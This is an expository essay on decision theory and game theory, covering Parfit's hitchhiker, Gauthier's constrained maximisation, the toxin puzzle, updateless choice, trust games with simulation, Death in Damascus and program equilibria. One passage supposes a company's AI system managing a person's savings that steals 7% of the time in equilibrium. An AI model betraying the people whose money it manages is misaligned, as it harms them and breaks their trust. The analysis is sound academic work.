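Later versions raise the stakes. In the one Yudkowsky and Soares use, the hitchhiker is dying and counts his death as a loss of $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town and can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* page quotes a version in which the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading faces. Both people are perfectly selfish, so the driver won't help out of kindness.

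### How well the driver must read faces

Write L for what the ride is worth to the hitchhiker, S for the payment and p for the driver's accuracy, and count staying in the desert as zero. The expected payoffs are:

- for a hitchhiker who would pay: p(L − S)
- for a hitchhiker who would not: (1 − p)L

If the ride is worth L, the payment is S, and the driver predicts correctly with probability p, it is better to be someone who would pay when p > L/(2L − S). For a ride worth $1,000,000 and a payment of $1,000, the threshold is about 50.03%. The threshold in Newcomb's problem was slightly higher, at 50.05%, because a one-boxer gives up the $1,000 in every case, while a hitchhiker pays only if he gets the ride. In Parfit's original story, the man risks only an unpleasant night. If the ride is worth $300 to him and he has promised $200, the driver has to be right more than 75% of the time for honesty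 to leave him better off.

The driver may be better at spotting honest people than dishonest ones. If she believes an honest hitchhiker with probability a and a dishonest one with probability b, the hitchhiker does better by being honest when a/b > L/(L − S). For the dying man, this threshold is only 1.001. According to another Alignment Forum page, the driver only needs to be fairly good at reading faces, provided that the improvement in the hitchhiker's chance of survival is worth more to him than $1,000.

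The driver also needs a reason to use her forecast. Suppose the detour costs her $100 and only one hitchhiker in twenty would pay. She would lose money by taking everyone, so she should pick up only those who look honest, which is profitable if her accuracy is above about 68%. If half of all hitchhikers would pay, taking everyone is profitable, and she should turn away people who look dishonest only if her accuracy is above 90%. If it is lower, she would take them too, and honesty would not affect anyone's chance of a ride.

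### Why both older theories refuse to pay

Now suppose the hitchhiker is standing at the cash machine. A causal decision theorist keeps the money because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. An evidential decision theorist keeps it too. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is evidence that it contains the large prize, but the hitchhiker already knows he is safe, so paying tells him nothing new about the rescue and leaves him $1,000 poorer. Both theorists could work this out in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay. A driver who reads intentions accurately therefore leaves them there, even though either would gladly have signed an enforceable contract to pay.

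Yudkowsky and Soares note that a transparent version of Newcomb's problem, due to Gary Drescher, has the same structure. The agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put $1 million in one only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the other after seeing that both are full. The most common view is that the agent should take both boxes, yet many people think the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people may be responding to vividly imagining death in the desert, or to the thought of cheating someone who saved their life. An agent following functional decision theory gives up the $1,000 in both cases, because the prediction depends on what its reasoning would conclude once it had been rescued or had seen two full boxes.

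Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that evidential decision theory gives odd advice about information. An evidential decision theorist facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. With it on, she would take one box, the predictor would foresee this, and she would probably become rich. Without it, she would take both boxes if she saw the million, so she would almost never see it. They think a rational agent should never expect to lose by learning something. They object to causal decision theory because it tells agents to stop using it in future problems of this kind if they can. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this and consider such inconsistency over time rational.

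### Updateless choice

An agent that makes an *updateless choice* follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, trace the idea to a decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. The hitchhiker compares two policies, "pay if I reach town" and "don't pay if I reach town", by valuing each as of the moment before the driver looked at him. If the driver is 99% accurate, the first is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 and the second 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. The first policy is better, so he pays when he reaches town. He uses the knowledge that he is safe to work out which part of the policy applies, but not to value the policies again.

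This can require much more than paying for a ride. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the $100. Before the toss, the policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays. Unlike the hitchhiker, who got his ride, this agent gives up $100 for a prize it knows it will never receive, and someone who would pay the driver may well be unwilling to do that.

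Updateless choice is also hard to define for an agent that is still working out what follows from what it knows. It is clear what the agent should believe about a coin before the toss, but much less clear what it should believe about the answer to a long calculation it hasn't done, because standard probability theory treats every logical truth as certain from the start. Demski and Garrabrant list this as an open problem.

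### Constrained maximisation

The driver in the story reads the hitchhiker's intentions, but the hitchhiker doesn't need to read the driver's. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier asked what happens when everyone in a population can partly read everyone else. His example was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the two players have agreed to cooperate.

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what is best for herself given what she expects of others, so she defects. A *constrained maximiser* is ready to cooperate with others who are ready to do the same. According to *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993), a constrained maximiser estimates how likely the other person is to cooperate, and cooperates exactly when she expects this to leave her better off than if nobody cooperated. Suppose the payoffs are 3 for defecting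 against a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. She then cooperates if she thinks the other person is more than 50% likely to cooperate. She knows that defecting would give her a higher payoff at that point, but she doesn't count this as a reason to defect.

Gauthier calls people *translucent* if others can tell their disposition more reliably than by guessing, but not with certainty. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability m, and otherwise both defect. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, she mistakes him for one of her own kind with probability e, and he exploits her. Otherwise both defect. Everyone gets 1 from mutual defection, so the expected payoffs are:

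- for a constrained maximiser: 1 + rm − (1 − r)e
- for a straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2re

The constrained maximiser gains 1 from each successful cooperation and loses 1 each time someone exploits her, while the straightforward maximiser gains 2 from each victim. The constrained maximiser does better when

m/e > 1 + 1/r.

Suppose that constrained maximisers make up half the population, recognise each other two times in three, and fall for a straightforward maximiser one time in five. They then average 1.23, while straightforward maximisers average 1.20. If constrained maximisers are only a quarter of the population, they average 1.02 and the others 1.10. At these rates of recognition, the break-even share is 3/7, or about 43%. A single constrained maximiser among straightforward ones can only lose, because she has nobody to cooperate with. However common constrained maximisers are, they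 do better than straightforward maximisers only if they recognise each other more than twice as often as they fall for a straightforward maximiser.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, points out that this calculation omits the case where one constrained maximiser recognises another but is not recognised in return. The second then exploits the first by accident. If each judges the other independently, recognising a fellow cooperator with probability a and mistaking a cheat for a cooperator with probability b, the condition for these payoffs becomes a/b > 1 + 1/r.

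Franssen also makes a more basic objection, that Gauthier's reasoning works only for one rational person joining a population that simply follows rules. If everyone is choosing a disposition, nobody can take r as given, since it depends on what the others choose. In the example above, if people gradually switched to whichever disposition did better, a population that started with more than 43% cooperators would end up with only cooperators, and one that started with fewer would end up with none.

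### Can anyone see a disposition?

Gauthier's argument also needs the premise, stated by Koons (1994), that a person is more likely to pass for a constrained maximiser if she really is one. The game theorist Ken Binmore objected in *Playing Fair* (1994) that dispositions are not visible. Parfit had seen the same difficulty. A selfish person may do best to seem trustworthy without being so. He would keep the promises that others can check, to protect his reputation, and break the ones he can break in secret. Parfit set the problem aside by supposing that cheap and accurate lie detectors had made everyone transparent.

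Gauthier replies that his argument requires only that people be translucent, and that others can in fact judge people's dispositions better than by guessing, though not with certainty. He adds that constrained maximisers have a strong reason to become good at spotting cheats, since this ability makes their disposition advantageous. This is reasonable, but cheats have just as strong a reason to become good at hiding. Only evidence about real people can show whether constrained maximisers recognise each other often enough, and are exploited rarely enough, for their disposition to benefit them.

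Binmore also complained in 1993 that rational cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma contradicts the logic of game theory. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, thinks Binmore is mistaken about what payoffs are. If payoffs are defined by what the player would choose in that very game, no player can cooperate against their own payoffs. Sugden takes payoffs to describe what a person prefers when no other rational player is involved in the decision. A theorist can then call cooperation rational without contradiction, but still has to give reasons for it.

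### From a rational disposition to a rational act

Even if the hitchhiker benefits from having a trustworthy disposition, he can ask at the cash machine whether paying is now rational. Gauthier argued in 1986 that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it is rational to have. Parfit denied this, using an example based on Schelling's work. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily crazy. He begs the robber to go on torturing him and to kill the children he loves. The robber can no longer influence him and can only run away. Taking the drug was rational, and taking an antidote while the robber was there would have been irrational. But what the man does under the drug is still irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality", and he thinks it can also describe someone who keeps a promise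 to their own disadvantage.

Parfit also gives a more formal argument. According to the self-interest theory, it is irrational to do what you believe is worse for you. Suppose the theory also implies that you should come to believe it is rational to keep a promise even when you believe doing so is worse for you. If the theory is true, this new belief is false, because the two contradict each other. If the theory is false, the fact that it implies you should hold the belief doesn't support the belief.

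A defender of Gauthier might answer that the self-interest theory supports a belief only while it is useful to hold. This would explain why, in another of Parfit's examples, it is irrational to keep ignoring threats when doing so is about to kill you. But Parfit replies that the belief in keeping promises can stop being useful too. Once others have let you into an agreement and you could gain by cheating, the self-interest theory implies that you should drop the belief. The hitchhiker is in this position when he arrives in town.

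The robbery shows that an act can be irrational even though it comes from a useful state of mind. It is weaker evidence about the hitchhiker, because the driver had to foresee the payment itself. The robber only needs to foresee that the man won't open the safe, and the raving is a side effect of the drug. An updateless agent could therefore agree that the raving is irrational and still think it rational to keep the safe shut.

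### The toxin puzzle

Many people feel that the hitchhiker owes the driver the money, which makes it hard to tell whether they think paying is rational or only fair. Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a case without this debt. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, and you may not arrange any outside incentive, such as a bet that you will drink it.

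Kavka thought a rational person would probably fail to get the money. You know tonight that you will have no reason to drink tomorrow afternoon, and you can't intend to do something you know you will have no reason to do. Parfit says much the same about the hitchhiker. Deciding to keep his promise would get him home, but Parfit argues that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

Gauthier came to think that it is rational to drink the toxin. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he dropped the claim that a rational disposition always makes the act rational, and proposed instead that an agent should carry out a plan if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. You should drink by this test, because a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither, and since you can see this tonight, you can intend to drink. The hitchhiker should pay for the same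 reason, since he is better off alive and $1,000 poorer than dead. The test also avoids the problem in Parfit's example about threats, because a man who is about to die for his policy would have been better off without it.

This puts Gauthier's later view between the older decision theories and updateless choice, as counterfactual mugging shows. An agent that hands over $100 after tails is worse off than if it had never had a policy of paying.

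| | CDT and EDT | Gauthier's later test | Updateless choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, safe in town | keep the money | pay | pay |
| Toxin, money in the bank | don't drink | drink | drink |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | refuse | refuse | pay |

A causal decision theorist will reply that Gauthier compares the wrong things. By the afternoon you have the million whether or not you accept the illness, so life without the million is no longer an option. Two-boxers make the same argument in Newcomb's problem, and anyone who rejected it there has the same grounds for rejecting it here.

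### How well people read one another

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*, tested whether strangers can tell who will cooperate. Groups of three talked for half an hour. Each person then played a single Prisoner's Dilemma for money with each of the other two, choosing in private and predicting the other player's choice. People cooperated 73.7% of the time. Predictions of cooperation were right 80.7% of the time, and predictions of defection were right 56.8% of the time, though only 26.3% of choices were defections. The probability of predicting this well by chance was below one in a thousand.

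The ability was real but modest. These figures imply that about 76% of all predictions were right, when always predicting cooperation would have been right almost 74% of the time. They also imply that players expected cooperation from about 89% of those who cooperated and about 60% of those who defected, a ratio of 1.5. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the condition above requires a ratio of more than 2 even when nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, so reading people this well would not make the cooperative disposition advantageous. For it to be advantageous at the experiment's rate of cooperation, the benefit of helping to the other person would have to be nearly four times what the helper gives up. This is only a rough test of Gauthier's theory, because some of the defectors may have been constrained maximisers who expected the other player to defect.

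Later results depend on whether people knew that a game was coming. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) let groups of three strangers chat and only afterwards told them about the game. The players' guesses about each other's choices were no better than chance. Crossed arms, leaning back and touching the hands or face, which earlier researchers had proposed as signs of a cheat, didn't predict defection. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) announced the game before the conversation and found that people could predict each other's choices. One explanation is that people pick up on how someone talks about a choice they are about to make, but can't tell much about a stranger's general character. That would be enough for the driver, who is listening to a promise, but it would help Gauthier's constrained maximisers less, because they need to recognise a lasting disposition.

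### Translucent players

People may also cooperate because they believe others can read them, even if that belief is false. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, give the example of two firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward and costs the other firm a large penalty. Each firm must first discuss its decision with its board, and believes that if it decides to sue, the decision may leak and the other firm would then sue as well. Neither sues if the penalty multiplied by the probability of a leak is greater than the reward. If the penalty is 100 times the reward, a leak probability just above 1% is enough to deter both firms.

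Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, apply the idea to people in experiments. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. A player who means to cooperate thinks that the other will cooperate with probability β. He also thinks that if he switches to defecting, the other will notice with probability α and defect in return. Cooperating is then worth βb − c to him and defecting is worth (1 − α)βb, so he should cooperate if

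αβb > c.

If helping is worth ten times what it costs and he is 80% confident in the other player, he only needs to believe that the other has more than a 12.5% chance of noticing. If helping is worth just twice what it costs, he needs to believe that the chance is more than 62.5%. In experiments, people do cooperate more as the benefit grows relative to the cost, and close to 80% cooperate when the ratio is ten to one.

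A causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning, because the player believes that his change of mind would show in time to cause the other to defect. The hitchhiker in town has no such reason to pay, because the driver has already acted. The model therefore implies that a player who knows what the other has chosen will defect. Capraro and Halpern cite an experiment by Shafir and Tversky that roughly fits this. In it, 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice, compared with 63% when they didn't.

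The players in such experiments are usually anonymous and sit at computers, so nobody can see them blush. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people still act on the belief that others may detect their intentions, because it serves them well in ordinary life. Other research supports part of this by showing that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. But nobody had measured α when Capraro and Halpern wrote. They also acknowledge that a rival model fits the same patterns of cooperation by assuming that people care about the total payoff and about whoever gets least.

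## The trust game and matching pennies: when being simulated helps and when it hurts

The driver in Parfit's story reads the hitchhiker's face at no cost. Usually it takes some effort to find out what another player will do, so it is tempting to skip the check and hope for the best. Kovařík and colleagues worked out how this temptation affects cooperation in games where one player can pay a fixed price to simulate the other. (The next section covers programs that simulate each other.)

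### Paying to simulate a partner

In a trust game, an investor decides whether to hand money to a manager. If the investor walks away, both get 0. If the investor hands over the money and the manager honours that trust, each gains 1. If the manager betrays it, the manager gets 2 and the investor loses 1. The manager never does worse by betraying, so the investor expects betrayal and walks away, and both get 0.

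Now suppose the manager acts through a program, which the investor can run in advance at a cost of c. The simulation shows exactly what the program will do, and the program can't detect whether it is being simulated. An investor who simulates then trusts the manager only if the program will honour the trust.

| | Manager honours trust | Manager betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Investor walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
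| Investor trusts blindly | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Investor simulates first | 1 − c, 1 | −c, 0 |

Let q be the probability that the manager betrays and s the probability that the investor simulates instead of trusting blindly. In an equilibrium where both players mix their options, each must be indifferent between the options it uses:

- for the investor, blind trust pays 1 − 2q and simulating pays 1 − q − c, which are equal when q = c
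- for the manager, honouring trust pays 1 and betraying pays 2(1 − s), which are equal when s = 1/2

So the manager betrays with probability c, the cost of a simulation, and the investor simulates half the time. The investor averages 1 − 2c and the manager averages 1, so both do better than they would by walking away as long as c is below 1/2. If a simulation costs 0.1, the manager betrays one time in ten, the investor catches half of these betrayals, and the investor averages 0.8 while the manager averages 1.

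As long as simulating the manager costs the investor something, the manager will sometimes betray. If the manager always honoured trust, the investor would stop paying for simulations, and the manager could then betray without being caught in advance. A simulation saves the investor 1 when it uncovers a betrayal and nothing otherwise, so it is worth its cost only if the manager betrays often enough.

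Lowering the simulation fee makes the manager betray less often, but it doesn't make the investor simulate more often. The investor's rate of simulating has to keep the manager indifferent between cooperating and betraying, and this rate doesn't depend on the fee because the manager doesn't pay it.

Low-cost simulation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a bad equilibrium remains at any positive simulation cost c. If the manager betrays with a probability of at least 1 − c, a simulation is too unlikely to find an honest program to be worth its cost. The investor walks away, so the manager gets 0 whatever the program does and has no reason to change it.

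Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which Alice considers letting a company's AI system manage $100,000 of savings. Honest management would earn each side $25,000, a dishonest system could take $150,000, and simulating the system costs Alice $7,000. In the cooperative equilibrium, the system steals 7% of the time. Alice simulates it five times in six, more often than in the game above, because stealing pays six times as much as honesty here and only twice as much there. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

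### Which games simulation improves

Kovařík and colleagues define trust games broadly, as games in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could publicly commit to a move first. They prove that in all these games, except some with tied payoffs, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any without it, as long as simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

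Outside this class, simulation can hurt either player. It can even hurt the simulator, as in the following game, where the row player can simulate the column player.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses Left, its dominant option, and the row player responds with Down, so the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1. If the row player is certain to simulate, the column player does better by choosing Right, because the row player then responds with Up, which gives the row player 1 and the column player 2. When simulation is free, this outcome becomes a second equilibrium. When simulation is subsidized, this outcome is the only equilibrium, so the ability to predict halves the row player's payoff.

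Simulation can also hurt both players when cooperation depends on privacy. Suppose two partners could earn 100 each from a business, but one of them would keep the profits in an account behind a four-letter password. The other partner wouldn't try to guess the password, because a guess would almost certainly be wrong and a wrong guess leads to prison. But if that partner could easily simulate the choice of password, they would steal the money. The password holder would foresee this and refuse to start the business.

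In some games, simulation helps only if it lowers the simulator's payoff by a moderate amount. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game that is unfair to the simulator if it never simulates and unfair to the other player if it always does. Either player can opt out, so both gain only when the deduction is large enough that the simulator doesn't always simulate but small enough that it sometimes does.

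Equilibria are easy to compute when simulating reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly and no two payoffs are exactly equal. Each player then uses at most two options, and the time to find all the equilibria grows only in proportion to the size of the payoff table. If some payoffs are equal, a simulation game can be as hard to solve as any other game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that determining whether simulation will help is co-NP-hard, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time for every large game.

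### When the simulator learns only the odds

In the cases so far, simulating the program has revealed even the result of a coin toss inside it. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulator who learns how likely the program is to pick each option but not which one it will pick.

In the trust game, this removes the whole benefit of simulation. An investor who has already paid for the simulation can't get the fee back, and will trust any program that betrays less than half the time. The manager therefore gains by raising the rate of betrayal towards one half, where the investor gains nothing on average by trusting. The investor can foresee this and so has no reason to pay for a simulation. In the only remaining equilibrium, the investor walks away.

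An investor who can also trust the manager partially is better off. In one example, full trust earns each side $20,000 if the manager's program honours it, but if the program betrays it, the investor loses $100,000 and the manager gains $100,000. Partial trust earns each side $10,000 if honoured, while a betrayal costs the investor $25,000 and earns the manager $25,000. If the program honours trust less than about 88% of the time, the investor prefers partial trust, which earns the manager much less. The manager therefore has a reason to choose a program that honours trust about 88% of the time, which still makes full trust worth about $5,900 to the investor. If a simulation costs $2,000, there is an equilibrium in which the manager uses this program 92% of the time and otherwise uses one that always betrays, and both sides make a profit.

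Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues find that this kind of simulation can also help when players have to coordinate as well as trust each other. It can preserve cooperation that a perfect simulation would destroy. The business partner from the earlier example could generate the password at random, and a simulator who learned only the odds would know nothing useful about the password.

### Matching pennies

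In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose the player who wants a match can predict the other with accuracy p and shows whatever it forecasts. The predicted player loses 1 with probability p and wins 1 with probability 1 − p, so its average loss per round is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

In matching pennies, the predicted player loses an average of 0.2 a round if the predictor is right 60% of the time and 1 a round if the predictor is always right. Because the players' interests are completely opposed, the predicted player can't gain from being predicted at any level of accuracy. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every game of this kind, the option to simulate never leaves the simulated player better off.

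In matching pennies, a player can defend against prediction by tossing a fair coin in private and showing whatever comes up. The forecast is then right half the time, however well the predictor knows the player, and the average loss is zero. The coin has to be fair, because a player known to show heads 55% of the time loses an average of 0.1 a round to an opponent who always shows heads. The result also has to stay private, because a predictor who sees one toss in five is right 60% of the time and wins an average of 0.2 a round.

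Randomizing can protect a player from being simulated, but the random choice has to happen inside the program that the opponent simulates. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. A player could send a robot that picks each move with probability one third, using random numbers the opponent can't foresee. An opponent who examines this robot learns only the odds and gains nothing. The player could instead choose at random between three robots, one for each move. The overall odds are the same, but an opponent who examines the chosen robot learns its move and wins. If the opponent can foresee the random numbers, neither method helps.

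People without a coin tend to follow patterns that others can exploit. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) mentions an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by predicting people's next moves. By October 2020 it had played about 2.2 million rounds and had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper described a game of matching pennies in which a man's life is at stake. The man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." Death will go to the city named in his appointment book, which he filled in weeks ago using very reliable predictions of where people would be. The man can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo. He dies if he is in the city the book names and lives otherwise.

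This is a problem for CDT because what the man expects to do changes where he thinks Death will be. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) works through a version in which he values his life at $1,000, the journey costs $1 and Death is never wrong. Suppose he starts out 90% sure that he will stay. He then thinks Death is probably in Damascus, so staying is worth $100 to him and leaving is worth $899. But as he becomes more confident that he will leave, he also becomes more confident that Death is in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better. A causal decision theorist doesn't have this problem in Newcomb's problem, because becoming surer of taking both boxes gives no reason to take only one.

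The man's beliefs stop shifting when he is 50.05% sure that he will stay. Both options then look equally good. Causal decision theorists disagree about what this implies, as Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, explains:

- Frank Arntzenius holds that a rational person must already be at this balance point, and should choose at random with the matching odds.
- James Joyce holds that the man should go on deliberating as long as doing so gives him free information. This brings him to the balance point, where he may pick either city.
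- Armendt thinks that CDT gives correct advice at every moment for the beliefs the man has then, so he may act before reaching the balance point if further thought is costly. In practice he can "just pick".

Whichever city the man picks, he will then have reason to wish he had picked the other. Armendt accepts this and doesn't think it makes the choice irrational.

Harper suggested tossing a coin. He relied on the idea of a *ratifiable* option, one that still looks best to an agent who is certain of choosing it. Neither city is ratifiable, but choosing between them with equal probability is. If Death can't foresee the toss, the man has a 50% chance of surviving. The toss doesn't help if Death can predict it, or if, in a variant by Paul Weirich, Death abandons his appointment book and hunts down anyone who decides at random.

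Ahmed devised a case in which a coin would help but a causal decision theorist won't pay for it. Travel is now free, and for $1 a stranger offers the man a coin that even Death can't predict. Without the coin he will certainly die, and with it he has an even chance of living. But at the balance point, CDT values going to either city at $500 and using the coin at $499. The causal decision theorist reasons that Death's destination is already fixed, so using the coin is no better than picking a city. Evidential and functional decision theorists both buy the coin.

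Soares and Levinstein add a third option, climbing Mount Olympus, to create a case that a defender of CDT can't fix with a better account of deliberation. If the man meets Death there, he gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $500 to him after the cost of the climb. If Death is elsewhere, he survives but the climb leaves him $1 worse off. Wherever Death is, both cities are better than Olympus, so a causal decision theorist goes to one of them and dies with nothing. Evidential and functional decision theorists make the climb and get $500. By the evidential calculation, climbing is better as long as Death predicts each choice correctly more than about 67% of the time.

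### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Someone could also make money from this instability. The Alignment Forum page *Death in Damascus* adds a ticket that costs $1 and pays $11 if the man survives. A causal decision theorist who doesn't update his beliefs while choosing buys the ticket when he chooses a city. After choosing, he expects to die, so he sells the ticket back for a cent.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this into a general argument against CDT. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, and both know her predictions are 75% accurate. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing the money, so he loses 25 cents on average, which he could avoid by buying neither.

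A causal decision theorist buys anyway. The seller can't have predicted that he would buy both boxes, so at least one is full. The probabilities he gives to each box being full must therefore add up to at least 1, so he gives at least one box a 50% or better chance of containing $3. He expects that box to be worth at least $1.50, and it costs only $1. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

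In a second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He has lost money for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

Neal defends CDT in the Newcomb insurance problem by arguing that nobody could realistically set the problem up. That defence is weaker here because the seller needs very little skill. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The causal decision theorist still values one of them at $1.05 or more, but the box he buys contains only 94.5 cents on average. He is safe only if he is completely unpredictable, and a deterministic program can't be unpredictable to someone who has its code.

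Tossing a private coin to choose a box would protect the buyer, but CDT gives him no reason to prefer doing so. It only permits the toss when the boxes look equally good, so a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically also follows CDT, and he loses money. The seller can also discourage tossing by watching the buyer and emptying both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. A causal decision theorist would then avoid the coin and go back to buying a box predictably.

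Ratifiability doesn't help a buyer without a private coin, since none of his three options is ratifiable. He could follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday, which would stop him from paying the 20 cents. But the original offer has no earlier decision, so he would still buy a box there.

A more promising repair is for the buyer to admit that he has no single probability for what is in each box. He could consider several probabilities and judge each option by the one that is worst for it. Each box might well be empty, so he buys neither. He can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so one can accept Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument and remain a two-boxer. The repair doesn't help on Mount Olympus, though, because a buyer who reasons this way still never chooses an option that is worse in every case. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, defends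 a different repair based on risk aversion, but regards the right response to pure instability as an open problem.

### The high/low card game

A predicted agent can also give away a secret through how it decides when to speak. In a game from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability x that the card is high. Alice loses x² dollars, so she wants Bob to think the card is low. Bob's payoff rewards him for stating what he believes. He can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

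Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, so both causal and evidential decision theorists would show it. But if Alice reasons this way, Bob knows that any card she hides is high. When she draws a high card, he will say 1 whether or not she shows it, and she will lose $1. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents.

| | Low card | High card | Average loss |
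|---|---|---|---|
| Alice shows low cards | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Alice never shows her card | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

Before the draw, Alice would therefore want to commit to hiding every card. An updateless agent would hide them all without a commitment. Demski and Garrabrant regard the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. When her card is low, Alice gives up 25 cents in return for saving 75 cents in a case she can already see did not happen.

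Randomising doesn't help Alice the way it helps a player in matching pennies. Suppose she tosses a private coin and shows half of her low cards, and Bob knows she does this. Two thirds of the cards she hides are then high, so each hidden card costs her about 44 cents. She hides three cards in four, so her average loss is 33 cents, more than if she never showed a card.

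## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code

In the trust game, only the investor could examine the other side's program. If both players act through programs that can read each other's code, cooperation can be stable even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, where defecting is the dominant option for both players.

### Program games and exact copies

In a *program game*, each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then picks a move in an ordinary game. The players get the payoffs that the ordinary game assigns to those moves. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee had studied programs that read each other in the 1980s.

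All three described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot. Suppose the payoffs are again 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. If both players submit CliqueBot, neither has a reason to switch:

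1. Each program finds that the other's code matches its own, so both cooperate and each player gets 2.
2. If one player submits anything else, the other player's CliqueBot finds a difference and defects.
3. The player who switched then gets 1 at most, which is less than 2.

In the ordinary dilemma, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains 1, because the other player's move stays the same. In the program game, submitting different code can change the other program's move, so a causal decision theorist can submit CliqueBot without violating their own theory.

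The arrangement fails if the two programs' texts differ by even one character. Adding a space to a comment doesn't change how a program works, but it makes both programs defect, and each player gets 1. The same happens if two programmers write the same idea in different languages. A programmer could give the program a list of acceptable partners, but would have to work out beforehand which programs belong on it.

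### Which outcomes can be stable

Tennenholtz also proved a *folk theorem*, a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) describe it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Payoffs are possible in a program equilibrium if and only if they meet two conditions. First, the players must be able to produce them by choosing their moves independently, at random if they like. Second, each player must get at least its *minimax* payoff, the lowest payoff that the others can hold it to when it gives its best response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax payoff is 1, because a player can always get at least 1 by defecting.

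The proof extends the idea behind CliqueBot. Each program checks that the other is the agreed one, plays its agreed part if so, and otherwise plays whatever holds the other player to its minimax payoff. The agreed parts can be unequal. Suppose the column player's program always cooperates, while the row player's program cooperates 60% of the time and defects 40% of the time. The row player averages 2.4 and the column player only 1.2, but the column player would get no more than 1 by submitting anything else. (A later section covers bargaining over unequal outcomes.)

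Players can make commitments of this kind without software. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a divorcing couple in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, hire a tough lawyer or handle the case alone. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, and a flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If legal fees are negligible, hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as every other choice, whatever the other spouse does. A flexible lawyer responds to the other lawyer's type, whereas CliqueBot responds to the other program's exact text. However, the example simply assumes that lawyers can recognise each other's types.

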